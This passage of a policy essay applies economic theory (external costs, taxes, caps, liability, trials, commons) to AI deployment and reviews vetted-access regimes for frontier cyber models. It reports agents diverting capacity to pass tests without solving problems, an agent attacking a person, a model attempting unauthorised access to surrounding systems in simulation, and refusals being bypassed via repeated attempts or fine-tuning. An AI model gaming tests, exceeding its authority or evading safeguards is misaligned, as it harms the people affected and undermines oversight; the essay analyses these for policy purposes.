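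Both situations are stable, which matches Kunreuther and Heal's result that, with identical firms, either everyone invests or no one does over a wide range of costs and risks. When enough of a firm's neighbours are unprotected, its incentive to invest can fall towards zero. Once all the firms are protected, they stay protected without enforcement. With these numbers, a firm finds protection worth buying as soon as 31 of the other 99 have it, so persuading about a third of the firms brings in the rest. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to firms that differ from one another and works out the conditions for this sort of tipping, where a change by some firms leads others to change.

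This helps to explain ordinary cybersecurity failures among AI deployers, such as the ShinyHunters theft of data from about 200 customers of a single software provider. It explains less about rare disasters, because the trap works only if trouble from elsewhere is common enough to make a firm's own precautions nearly pointless. In the 100-deployer example, another deployer's accident would strike in fewer than one year in ten. The trap also requires the deployer to have something of its own to protect. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent lost nothing when the agent attacked Shambaugh, so assurances that other operators were being careful would not have given the operator a reason to be careful too.

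### Two economic models of AI deployment

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) applies the external-cost argument to a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment earns more, but it gives attackers more ways in and makes a successful breach more damaging. Choi also assumes that more capable systems get broader access to data and more power to act, because companies' controls have not kept up. As a result, when breaches are costly, better AI can lead a cautious firm to deploy less of it, because over some range each improvement adds more to the security burden than to productivity.

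Choi's firm therefore deploys less than it would if there were no cyberattacks. It still deploys more than is best for everyone, because some of the damage falls on customers, partners and others outside the firm. If a breach costs outsiders *e* dollars for every dollar it costs the firm, the best level of deployment is the one the firm would choose if its own breach losses were (1 + *e*) times as large.

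Choi illustrates this with four industries, ranking their losses by IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. The table gives deployment on an index where 4 is what a firm would choose if breaches cost nothing. The last column applies Choi's formula for a regulator who can set both deployment and security spending.

| Industry | Assumed outside damage per $1 of the firm's own | Firm's choice | Best level if a regulator controls deployment only | Best level if it also controls security spending |
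|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The firms also underspend on security. In financial services, a firm spends about 0.58 units on defence per unit of deployment, compared with 1.24 at the social optimum. A regulator who could require the higher spending could allow twice as much deployment.

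The size of these gaps depends almost entirely on the assumed damage to outsiders. Choi has no data on that damage and presents the numbers only as illustrations. The healthcare row implies that hospitals should deploy no AI at all, which is a reason to doubt the numbers. This happens because the model counts the harm a breach does to outsiders but not the benefits they get from deployment, and most of a hospital's benefits go to patients. Choi also leaves out AI used for defence, attackers who adapt, and competition between firms. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since it follows whenever outsiders bear some of the damage and get none of the benefit.

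*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, considers a different danger, in which firms' own AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to something the owner did not ask for, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Owners know this happens but cannot directly prevent it. As agents divert more capacity across the economy, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

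Pinter finds that markets partly keep this in check. The agents care about their firm's profits as well as their test scores. When many agents divert capacity, firms do less useful work and hire fewer people, so wages fall. Lower wages make each unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop diverting. But this effect weakens as disaster becomes more likely, because disaster would wipe out profits but not test scores. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, and they divert more.

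If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into very different states. In one illustration, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, agents divert about 3% of capacity in the good state and 87% in the bad one. Each state sustains itself because agents have reason to divert more when they expect more diversion. A third state, at about 35%, is unstable.

Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. This is close to the 100-deployer example, but with so many firms that each has a negligible effect on the common risk and ignores it completely. Firms install too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In one worked case, the best level is 14% below what firms choose. Disaster risk is only part of the reason, because more capacity also pushes up wages, which encourages diversion. That effect would remain even if the risk never changed.

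To get a sense of realistic values, Pinter asked four commercial AI models, three times each, to estimate how agents would behave in an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers put diversion at 1 to 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1 to 1.3%, which leads to a single, fairly good state. But two of the 36 alternative scenarios imply disaster risks of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and says the low diversion is mostly an assumption supplied by the models. AI models' guesses about how AI agents behave are weak evidence about both diversion and disaster risk.

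In Meng's model, people also use AI too much, partly because each person's use raises the standard by which others are judged. The argument holds in all three models, though their settings are quite different. None of them tests it on observed behaviour, so the evidence that real deployers take too much risk still comes from cases like those at curl and matplotlib.

### When deployment benefits other people

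So far, the argument counts only the harm that deployers do to others. If each deployment also brings other people a benefit *B*, the group is better off whenever *g* + *B* > *pL*, but the deployer still goes ahead whenever *g* exceeds its own share of the loss. In the 100-deployer example, all 100 deployments are worth having if each benefits others by more than $10 million. At $15 million each, the group gains $1.3 billion a year if all 100 deploy but only $900 million if just the twenty do, so the restriction would cost the group $400 million a year.

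People can also deploy too little when the benefit to others is large enough. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software may protect millions of users by using AI to find and fix security flaws, but earn nothing for it. With almost no personal gain, even a small expense or effort is enough to stop the work. Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning similarly suggests that firms will protect themselves too little, since a firm that protects itself also protects its neighbours, who pay nothing for it.

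The strength of the defence objection in practice depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. The tools that made curl safer also help attackers, and Chan and colleagues leaned towards the view that attackers gain more from easier fine-tuning. The balance may also differ by field. A software maintainer can send out a fix within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to make and distribute, so spreading the same capability widely is more likely to favour defenders in software than in biology.

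Research has a similar effect because a discovery helps people who did not pay for it. Heal and Kunreuther note that their theory covers some aspects of investment in research. But each new deployer probably adds less benefit than the one before. If ninety laboratories already use a model to look for new antibiotics, the ninety-first is likely to find less that is new, but it is as likely as any of the others to cause an accident.

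The effect of competition is less clear. It lowers prices for customers, a benefit that deployers do not keep. It can also make a deployer's gain larger than the group's, because profits taken from a rival add nothing to the group's total. If half of the $50 million that each of the twenty gains were profit taken from rivals, deployment by those twenty would add only $100 million a year to the total instead of $600 million. Competition may also push firms to adopt AI before their controls are ready, a possibility that Choi mentions but does not model.

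Pinter has an example in which more AI in one industry makes people better off, even though the agents there misuse some of it. Agents in the software industry divert 61% of their capacity, while those in the device industry divert 0.25%. More AI in the device industry produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and valuable, so the software agents shift capacity back to useful work. A small expansion in devices raised welfare in 25 of 27 variations but reduced total diversion in only 14, so much of the gain came from extra production rather than lower risk. The effect disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. The example gives good reason to doubt that every cut in deployment helps, but it is weak evidence that expansion usually makes things safer.

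Another objection is that the historical record does not bear out Bostrom and colleagues' principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes that they admit this. People who acted without permission have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues' thresholds of 0.54 and 1 also assume that good and bad initiatives are equally common. If most contested initiatives are good, people should act alone more readily than those thresholds imply. But the record is mostly about mistakes that people could survive and learn from, so it is weak evidence about a rare mistake that they could not survive.

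The larger the possible loss, the more a deployment must benefit other people to justify its risk. If an accident in the 100-deployer example cost $200 billion instead of $20 billion, each of the eighty deployers, with a private gain of $10 million, would have to bring other people more than $190 million a year in benefits for its deployment to be worthwhile overall. A firm that uses AI to answer customers' emails is unlikely to do that, but a laboratory that uses it to develop a widely used vaccine might.

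## Which remedy fits which harm: a tax, a cap, liability or self-government?

In the 100-deployer example, the twenty with large gains could pay the other eighty to hold back, and everyone would be better off than if all 100 deployed. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can settle many harms through such bargains. If everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement with the largest total gain. Who holds the rights at the start affects only who pays whom.

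PocketOS and its customers could strike such a bargain. Shambaugh and the operator of Rathbun could not, because nobody knew beforehand whom the agent would attack. Bargaining is also difficult when the harm is spread over many people. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million in expected damage from one deployment falls on ten million outsiders. Each has an expected loss of $1.50 a year, which is too little to make negotiating worthwhile, and anyone who did pay for negotiations would be paying for everyone else's benefit too. For this reason, Coase himself thought government regulation might do better for smoke pollution, which affects many people at once.

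### A charge equal to the damage

Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), argued for taxing an activity by the amount of its external cost, so that the person deciding faces the full cost. If each deployer in the 100-deployer example pays $20 million a year, the eighty who would gain only $10 million stop and the twenty who gain $50 million continue. (The exact external cost is $19.8 million, since each deployer already bears $0.2 million of its own expected damage.) The group's net gain is then $600 million a year, the highest possible. The tax also raises $400 million, which, shared equally, gives every deployer $4 million. That is exactly what each expects to lose from the twenty's accidents, so nobody has to organise side payments.

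The regulator does not need an exact estimate here. Any charge between $9.8 million and $49.8 million has the same effect, because no deployer's gain lies in that range. If gains were spread more evenly, an error in the estimate would allow some harmful deployments or prevent some useful ones.

Differences in risk are a bigger problem. Suppose four of the twenty are careless and each has a 1-in-100 chance of an accident each year. Each of the four then does $200 million of expected damage, but will still pay the $20 million charge to earn $50 million, and the group of twenty loses $120 million a year. A charge that matched each deployer's risk would stop the four, but the regulator would have to know which they were. A flat charge also gives deployers no new reason to be careful. Suppose instead that all twenty have the same risk as the other sixteen, and the regulator halves the charge for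 deployers that buy the $1 million monitoring that halves their risk. All twenty would buy it, and the group would gain $780 million.

Regulators rarely have the estimates they need to set a tax equal to the marginal damage. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), Baumol and Oates noted that such taxes had seldom proved feasible. They proposed choosing an acceptable level of pollution and adjusting the charge until polluters meet it. Regulators could do the same for AI spam, since they can observe its volume more easily than they can value the damage.

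### A price or a cap

A regulator can also set the number of deployments and let the price adjust. If it auctions twenty permits in the 100-deployer example, the eighty deployers with small gains will bid at most $9.8 million each, so the twenty with large gains will outbid them and the group again gains $600 million. If the regulator gives out the permits by lottery, about sixteen go to deployers with small gains and four to those with large gains. The winners earn $360 million and cause $400 million of expected damage, so the group loses $40 million on average. Letting the winners sell their permits would fix this, because the deployers with large gains would buy them.

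A charge and an auctioned cap work equally well when the regulator knows what deployers stand to gain. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the regulator doesn't know this. A charge based on a wrong estimate of the gains leads to the wrong number of deployments, while a cap keeps the number fixed even when changing it would be better.

In a hypothetical industry, the first firm to deploy gains about $100 million, and each further firm gains $1 million less than the one before. The regulator's estimate of these gains is wrong by $6 million per firm, but the regulator doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. The regulator can tax each deployment $20 million, which leads to either 74 or 86 deployments, or issue 80 permits. The table shows how far each option falls short of the best outcome.

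| How damage grows | Loss with a $20m charge | Loss with 80 permits |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployment adds $20m | None | $18m |
| The first 70 add nothing, then each adds $2m more than the last | $24m | $6m |

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a cap is Δ = σ²(*g* − *d*)/(2*g*²), where σ is the typical error in the regulator's estimate, *g* is how fast the gain from one more deployment falls, and *d* is how fast the damage from one more deployment rises. In the example σ is 6 and *g* is 1, so Δ is $18 million when *d* is 0 and −$18 million when *d* is 2. A charge is better when damage grows at a steady rate, and a cap is safer when the damage from each further deployment rises steeply. Uncertainty about the size of the damage does not by itself favour either one, since it makes both equally likely to be set at the wrong level.

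For AI, this means the size of a possible accident does not settle the choice between a charge and a cap. In the 100-deployer example, an accident costs $20 billion, but each deployment adds the same $20 million of expected damage, so a charge works well. A cap makes more sense when harms overwhelm a fixed capacity, such as the number of reports a small security team can check. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits neither case. Because a single release makes the weights available to anyone, the practical choice is between allowing none and allowing any number.

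Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's 1974 analysis to harms that depend on an accumulated stock and found that, for climate change, a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a cap. One year's emissions barely change the stock of greenhouse gases, so the damage from each extra tonne is nearly constant. The same reasoning may apply to deepfake models, since one more adapter adds little to the tens of thousands already online. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that separate jurisdictions that affect one another should each use the 1974 test if their uncertainties are independent. That condition may fail for AI, because jurisdictions worldwide use the same models and chips, so their costs probably rise and fall together.

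Trading can also go wrong when permits cover unequal risks. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits may be more efficient than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. The risk from a permit to deploy an AI model depends on who buys it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. At an auction, the four careless deployers would outbid the eighty as easily as the careful sixteen would.

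### Liability or rules set in advance

Liability works like a charge that the deployer pays only after causing harm. It gives deployers a reason to take care without anyone measuring risk beforehand, because a deployer that halves its chance of an accident also halves what it expects to pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell gave four tests for choosing between liability and safety rules set in advance.

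Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than officials do. For example, a firm whose agent answers customers' emails knows its own data and tasks. But a hobbyist who downloads a model usually cannot tell whether it could help someone make a pathogen, while its developer or a government laboratory might know.

Liability does little to deter a deployer with few assets, who has little to lose in court. In the 100-deployer example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a lawsuit outweighs a $10 million gain only if the deployer could lose more than about $10 billion.

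People who cause harm may escape a lawsuit because their victims do not know who they are, as with Rathbun's anonymous operator. Victims may also have each lost too little to sue, or be unable to prove the cause.

Liability costs money to administer only when a case arises, while advance rules cost money for every deployer, including those who cause no harm. Approving every new version of Qwen on Hugging Face before release would take about 200 decisions a day, and Qwen is only one family of models.

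Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, while the risk that those responsible can't pay or will escape suit favours regulation. Many activities call for both. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is a good case for liability, because the company is easy to identify, can afford to pay, and knew more than any regulator about what it had told its agent to do. Liability is very poorly suited to a pathogen built with a model's help, because the damage could exceed anyone's assets and the culprit would be in hiding or dead.

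### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Whether liability deters a deployer also depends on how likely the deployer thinks an accident is. Suppose it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year when the real chance is 1 in 1,000. It then expects to pay $2 million a year in damages, when the correct figure is $20 million. With $10 million to gain, it will go ahead, even if it has enough money to pay in full.

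*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model of this kind of disagreement. A single developer sells an AI product to a population of *N* people over two periods. Each user benefits, but each use also harms everyone by an uncertain amount. The developer bears only its own share of that harm and tends to expect less harm than the regulator does. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

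If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, charging the developer afterwards for the actual damage gives the best outcome. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects too small a bill and releases too readily. The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. But that charge leads to exactly the right decisions only if it corrects for the developer's own beliefs, including what it expects to learn from testing. Pessimistic developers would pay less, so a developer asked for its beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic.

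Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users directly. If expected harm is low enough, the developer may release to everyone at once. Otherwise, the regulator allows a trial with a limited number of people, then approves a full release or orders the product's withdrawal, depending on the results. This gives the best outcome in their model, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

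The best trial size is κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)) users, up to a maximum of κ, where *N* is the population and κ is the number of users at which the trial is certain to be informative. A smaller α makes a small trial more likely to be informative. Λ is the expected later benefit per person divided by the expected net harm per person during the trial, adjusted for the weight of each period. If the trial is uninformative, the product stays off the market. With a population of one million, κ at 10,000, α at 0.5 and Λ at 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 users and an even chance of being informative. If the trial were twice as harmful, Λ would halve and the best size would fall to 625.

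The result against taxes applies only to the size of the trial. A single tax rate gets that size wrong because more optimistic developers respond to the same rate by running larger trials. A tax does work for the final release decision in this model, since the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial product and the whole sale price for a harmful one. Taking the whole price amounts to a ban, however. The case for direct limits is stronger when developers cannot pay for all the damage, because the testing rule still works then.

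Britain's financial regulator introduced similar trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial.

Rare disasters are hard to detect in a trial. If twenty deployers with the 1-in-1,000 risk ran a trial for a year, the chance of seeing an accident would be about 2%. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 deployer-years. A trial for such risks would have to look for warning signs, such as whether the AI model can help with dangerous laboratory work, instead of waiting for an accident. The second stage also requires a product that can be withdrawn. When a release is irreversible, the best policy in the theoretical model is a single decision to allow the release only if its benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. This applies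 to published weights, although a developer could still run a trial through a hosted service before publishing them.

The model has only one developer, so it does not show how a regulator would run trials for thousands of modifiers. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence (2023, revised 2024)*, also let the developer choose how innovative to make the product. In that version, testing and approval did not guarantee the best outcome, because the developer might choose poorly before the regulator became involved.

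### Can deployers govern themselves?

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin applied the external-cost argument to a shared pasture and said herders would overgraze it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone. She documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without private ownership or state control.

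*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies shared AI projects using the eight conditions that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource. In these arrangements, the resource and its users have clear boundaries. The rules suit local conditions and balance what people take against what they contribute. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. The users, or monitors who answer to them, check on behaviour. Penalties start small and grow with the offence. Disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply. Governments let the users organise. Large systems have smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

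Anonymous deployers around the world do not meet most of these conditions. Anyone can download open weights, so nobody can say who the users are. Rathbun's operator spread requests across several providers to avoid being watched. Graduated penalties work only if offenders keep the same identity, but the operator of the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case returned within days of a ban. Shambaugh had no easy way to settle his dispute with someone he could not find. Deployers are largely free to organise, but that achieves little without the other conditions.

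The incentives also differ from those in a fishery. People who overfish reduce their own future catch, while copying a model does not use it up. Rules that deployers set for themselves would also do little to protect outsiders, who bear most of the harm.

Self-government is more likely to work in smaller communities that can control who takes part. Copying software takes nothing from other users, but reviewing contributions uses up volunteers' time, which they have a strong reason to protect. Matplotlib's requirement that a human understand each submission and curl's decision to end its bounty were both attempts to protect it. Neither could stop an outsider's agent from publishing an attack elsewhere. Model repositories could act as the larger groups in a nested system. Hawkins and colleagues found far more deepfake variants on Civitai than on Hugging Face, which suggests that a site's rules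 or customs may matter, although the two sites also attract different users.

Garrido-Merchán is more hopeful about commons for AI, citing examples such as data cooperatives and BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. These projects exist mainly to share data, computing power or models, so they are better evidence that people can build AI together than that they can limit one another's use of it.

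### Taxes and permits proposed for AI

Few of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 would put a price on accidents or misuse. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the American proposals and finds three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to spread the gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the power that companies use to run AI models.

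| Proposal | What it charges for | Harm it would price |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax, approved by state lawmakers | Data centres' electricity use | Strain on the power supply |
| Senator Warren's call for an AI tax | Not settled; attention to data centres' energy use | Mainly energy costs |
| Senator Sanders's wealth fund bill | A one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock | None directly; it shares the gains |
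| Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | None directly; it pays for worker support, infrastructure and environmental measures |
| Token tax | Units of text that AI services sell | Use of AI in general |
| Bornstein and Bedi's allowances | Power used to run models | Emissions |
| Bornstein and Bedi's safety deposit | Money returned with interest if a model causes no safety problems | Accidents and misuse |

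Computing power and tokens are easy to measure but are poor indicators of danger. Rathbun's article took very little computing, while a company that summarises millions of harmless documents uses a great deal. A token tax would also miss models that people run on their own machines. Faivre and Cen warn that firms might build their own models to avoid a tax on hosted services, and downloading open weights is even easier. They mention exempting open-weight models as one design option, which would spare volunteers and researchers the tax but make the models with the least oversight relatively cheaper.

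Under Bornstein and Bedi's plan, a regulator gives each company free allowances equal to the number of computations it performs, multiplied by a benchmark for power per computation and an adjustment factor. Companies that use less power than the benchmark can sell their surplus. In their model, a computation costs *a*, the allowance it uses costs *b*, and *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves results. The price of allowances reduces the number of computations a company performs from (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). If *k* is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the computation, computing falls by about 29%. However, allowances grow with a company's output, so the plan does not firmly cap the total. The fall in computing would reduce emissions but might not affect the most dangerous uses.

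The safety deposit, which Bornstein and Bedi mention only briefly, comes closest to putting a price on accidents. It would work like liability paid in advance, so a company could not escape it by going bankrupt. But the deposit would have to be nearly $10 billion to deter a deployer with $10 million to gain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of forfeiting it, and few companies could raise that much.

Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of large models that people can use for good or harm. The tax would fall on the companies that gain most, but it would give them little reason to prevent any particular harm because it doesn't distinguish harmful uses from good ones. The revenue could still pay for oversight. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for AI testing. Faivre and Cen also argue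 that it may be wrong to tax some harms, such as privacy violations and discrimination, because doing so implies that a violation is acceptable if it is paid for. Sexual deepfakes made without consent seem to belong with these harms.

The table below matches remedies to harms. Guerreiro and colleagues' model of AI supports using trials, and Faivre and Cen argue against using taxes for rights violations. The other matches are inferences that apply older economic theory to AI.

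| Kind of harm | Example | Remedy that fits best | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harms that add up steadily | Spam | A charge per act | Nobody can tell agents from people |
| Small harms that overwhelm a fixed capacity | Floods of security reports | A cap on numbers | Senders use many identities |
| An accident by a known firm that can pay | The false tip to the Philadelphia police | Liability | Each victim loses too little to sue |
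| An accident too costly for the deployer | The $20 billion loss in the 100-deployer example | Safety rules in advance, plus liability | There are too many deployers to inspect |
| A disputed risk from a product that can be withdrawn | A new hosted model | A limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | The harm is too rare to appear in a trial |
| Ruinous harm from a single act | Release of a pathogen | Approval or refusal before anyone gets access | The capability is already public |
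| A violation of someone's rights | Sexual deepfakes | Prohibition, with damages for victims | The makers are anonymous |
| Wear on a community's shared effort | Matplotlib reviewers' time | The community's own rules | Outsiders ignore the rules |

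## How do central limits on access work, and what do they cost?

Requiring approval before anyone gets access is the best-fitting remedy when a single act could cause ruinous harm. In 2026, developers made most of these approval decisions themselves. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers, or on those of a few cloud companies, can decide who uses which of the model's abilities and for what purpose. Ideally, this would lead to the best arrangement in the 100-deployer example, where the twenty deployers with large gains go ahead and the other eighty hold back. But the developer must first identify those twenty, and it usually wants to sell to them as well.

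### The parts of an access regime

A gatekeeper first finds out who the applicant is, because it can do little to enforce its rules against someone who can return under another name. For example, an individual applying to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security work, must be an adult with a paid plan, register at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, and pass an identity check. OpenAI then weighs the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant is likely to improve security for others, and may still refuse. The physical key makes an account harder to steal or rent out, which matters because some of the misusers Anthropic found had come in through resellers or stolen access keys.

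The gatekeeper then assigns tiers of access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three for AI as a whole. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously, and the weights of these models could be published. Researchers and businesses would use stronger models under controls that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and the gatekeeper would log what they did.

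Toh and Jain assign a model to a tier based on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest of these results sets the tier, so a teaching model that could also run for days with authority over outside systems would probably land in the top one. This errs towards caution, since a fairly weak model used in a power station could face the rules for frontier models. Developers' own tiers usually sort customers as well as models, so the same model refuses some customers and helps others.

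Each tier has limits on use. Daybreak customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers. Fine-tuning needs separate limits, because a customer who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. A gatekeeper can exclude its strongest models from fine-tuning, screen the training examples, or test the altered model before the customer may use it. Toh and Jain also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Testing is therefore safer than screening, but the gatekeeper has to repeat the tests for every altered model.

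Monitoring catches some of the misuse that checks made before granting access miss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers that look for signs of abuse, and later review. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI refuses more requests and looks across conversations, since a user can split an attack into several innocent-looking questions. Looking across conversations requires records, which some customers don't want anyone to keep. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default storage period of 30 days for the company's most restricted models. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run the checks on records in the customer's own infrastructure.

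The gatekeeper can also withdraw access by slowing a customer's requests, closing the account or retiring the model. Governments can force a withdrawal too. In 2026, US export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations only after the government approved. Withdrawing access doesn't affect what a customer already has, so malware the model wrote earlier still works after the account closes.

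### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and attackers could have used the same ability.

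Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than forty others that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

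Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives more detail on the test for admission. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test therefore chiefly measured how many other people an applicant could protect, the benefit to others, *B*, in the earlier argument. That is a sensible way to ration a capability, but it gives little indication of whether every employee with access can be trusted.

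Anthropic at first withheld the whole model from the public, then later began selling the same underlying model under two names. Fable is for general customers and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger, three-tier verification programme to applications from security teams, and said the Glasswing members would move into one of the tiers.

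By June the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could only give defenders more time. How much that time helps depends on how many flaws get fixed, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing them is now the bottleneck, as the maintainers of curl also found. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the software became.

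Unauthorised users may also have got past the limits. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentions reports, made within weeks of the announcement, that a group had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models.

### OpenAI's vetted access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI chose to sell GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers and restrict only its advanced cyber abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the company's rules, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

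The evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write attacks based on known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws the maintainers hadn't known about. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

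Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Daybreak has two vetted tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red is for approved organisations that write attacks to test systems with permission, and individuals cannot apply. In early September OpenAI said that Blue customers would get access to Astra for advanced work after the first testers, but in late November only Red customers had Astra with fewer refusals. Blue customers got the same safeguards on Astra as unvetted users, although they met fewer refusals on some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

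The safeguards on the public version are much better than earlier ones, but some attempts still get past them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures may draw attention to an account, which is why refusals need to be backed by monitoring and identity checks.

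Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI relies on training to prevent this, and on monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. In a simulation based on the break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself.

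### Cloud providers as a second gatekeeper

A developer that sells through cloud companies shares control over access with them, and either can cut a customer off. Glasswing participants could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry as well as from Anthropic directly, and OpenAI offers some Daybreak models through Bedrock. A cloud company may know who pays the bill, where the customer operates and what else the customer runs, while the developer usually knows more about what a suspicious request means.

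Governments are already trying to control rented computing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Just Security argues for similar controls in the US, where officials could license training runs above a set amount of computing power and give developers access to that power only after a risk assessment. A handful of firms make the chips and a few cloud companies rent them out, so officials would have few parties to watch. These controls would reach developers far better than independent deployers, however, because running or fine-tuning a model takes much less computing than training one.

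Cloud companies have their own interests in who gets access. Amazon offers AI models to businesses through Bedrock and also develops its own Nova models, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft were also among the first organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview.

### What the law lets officials stop

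California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do. According to Just Security, neither lets a regulator halt a deployment or demand substantive safety measures. Under California's law, a developer whose model could cause 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage only has to report its precautions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown switch and let the state sue over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

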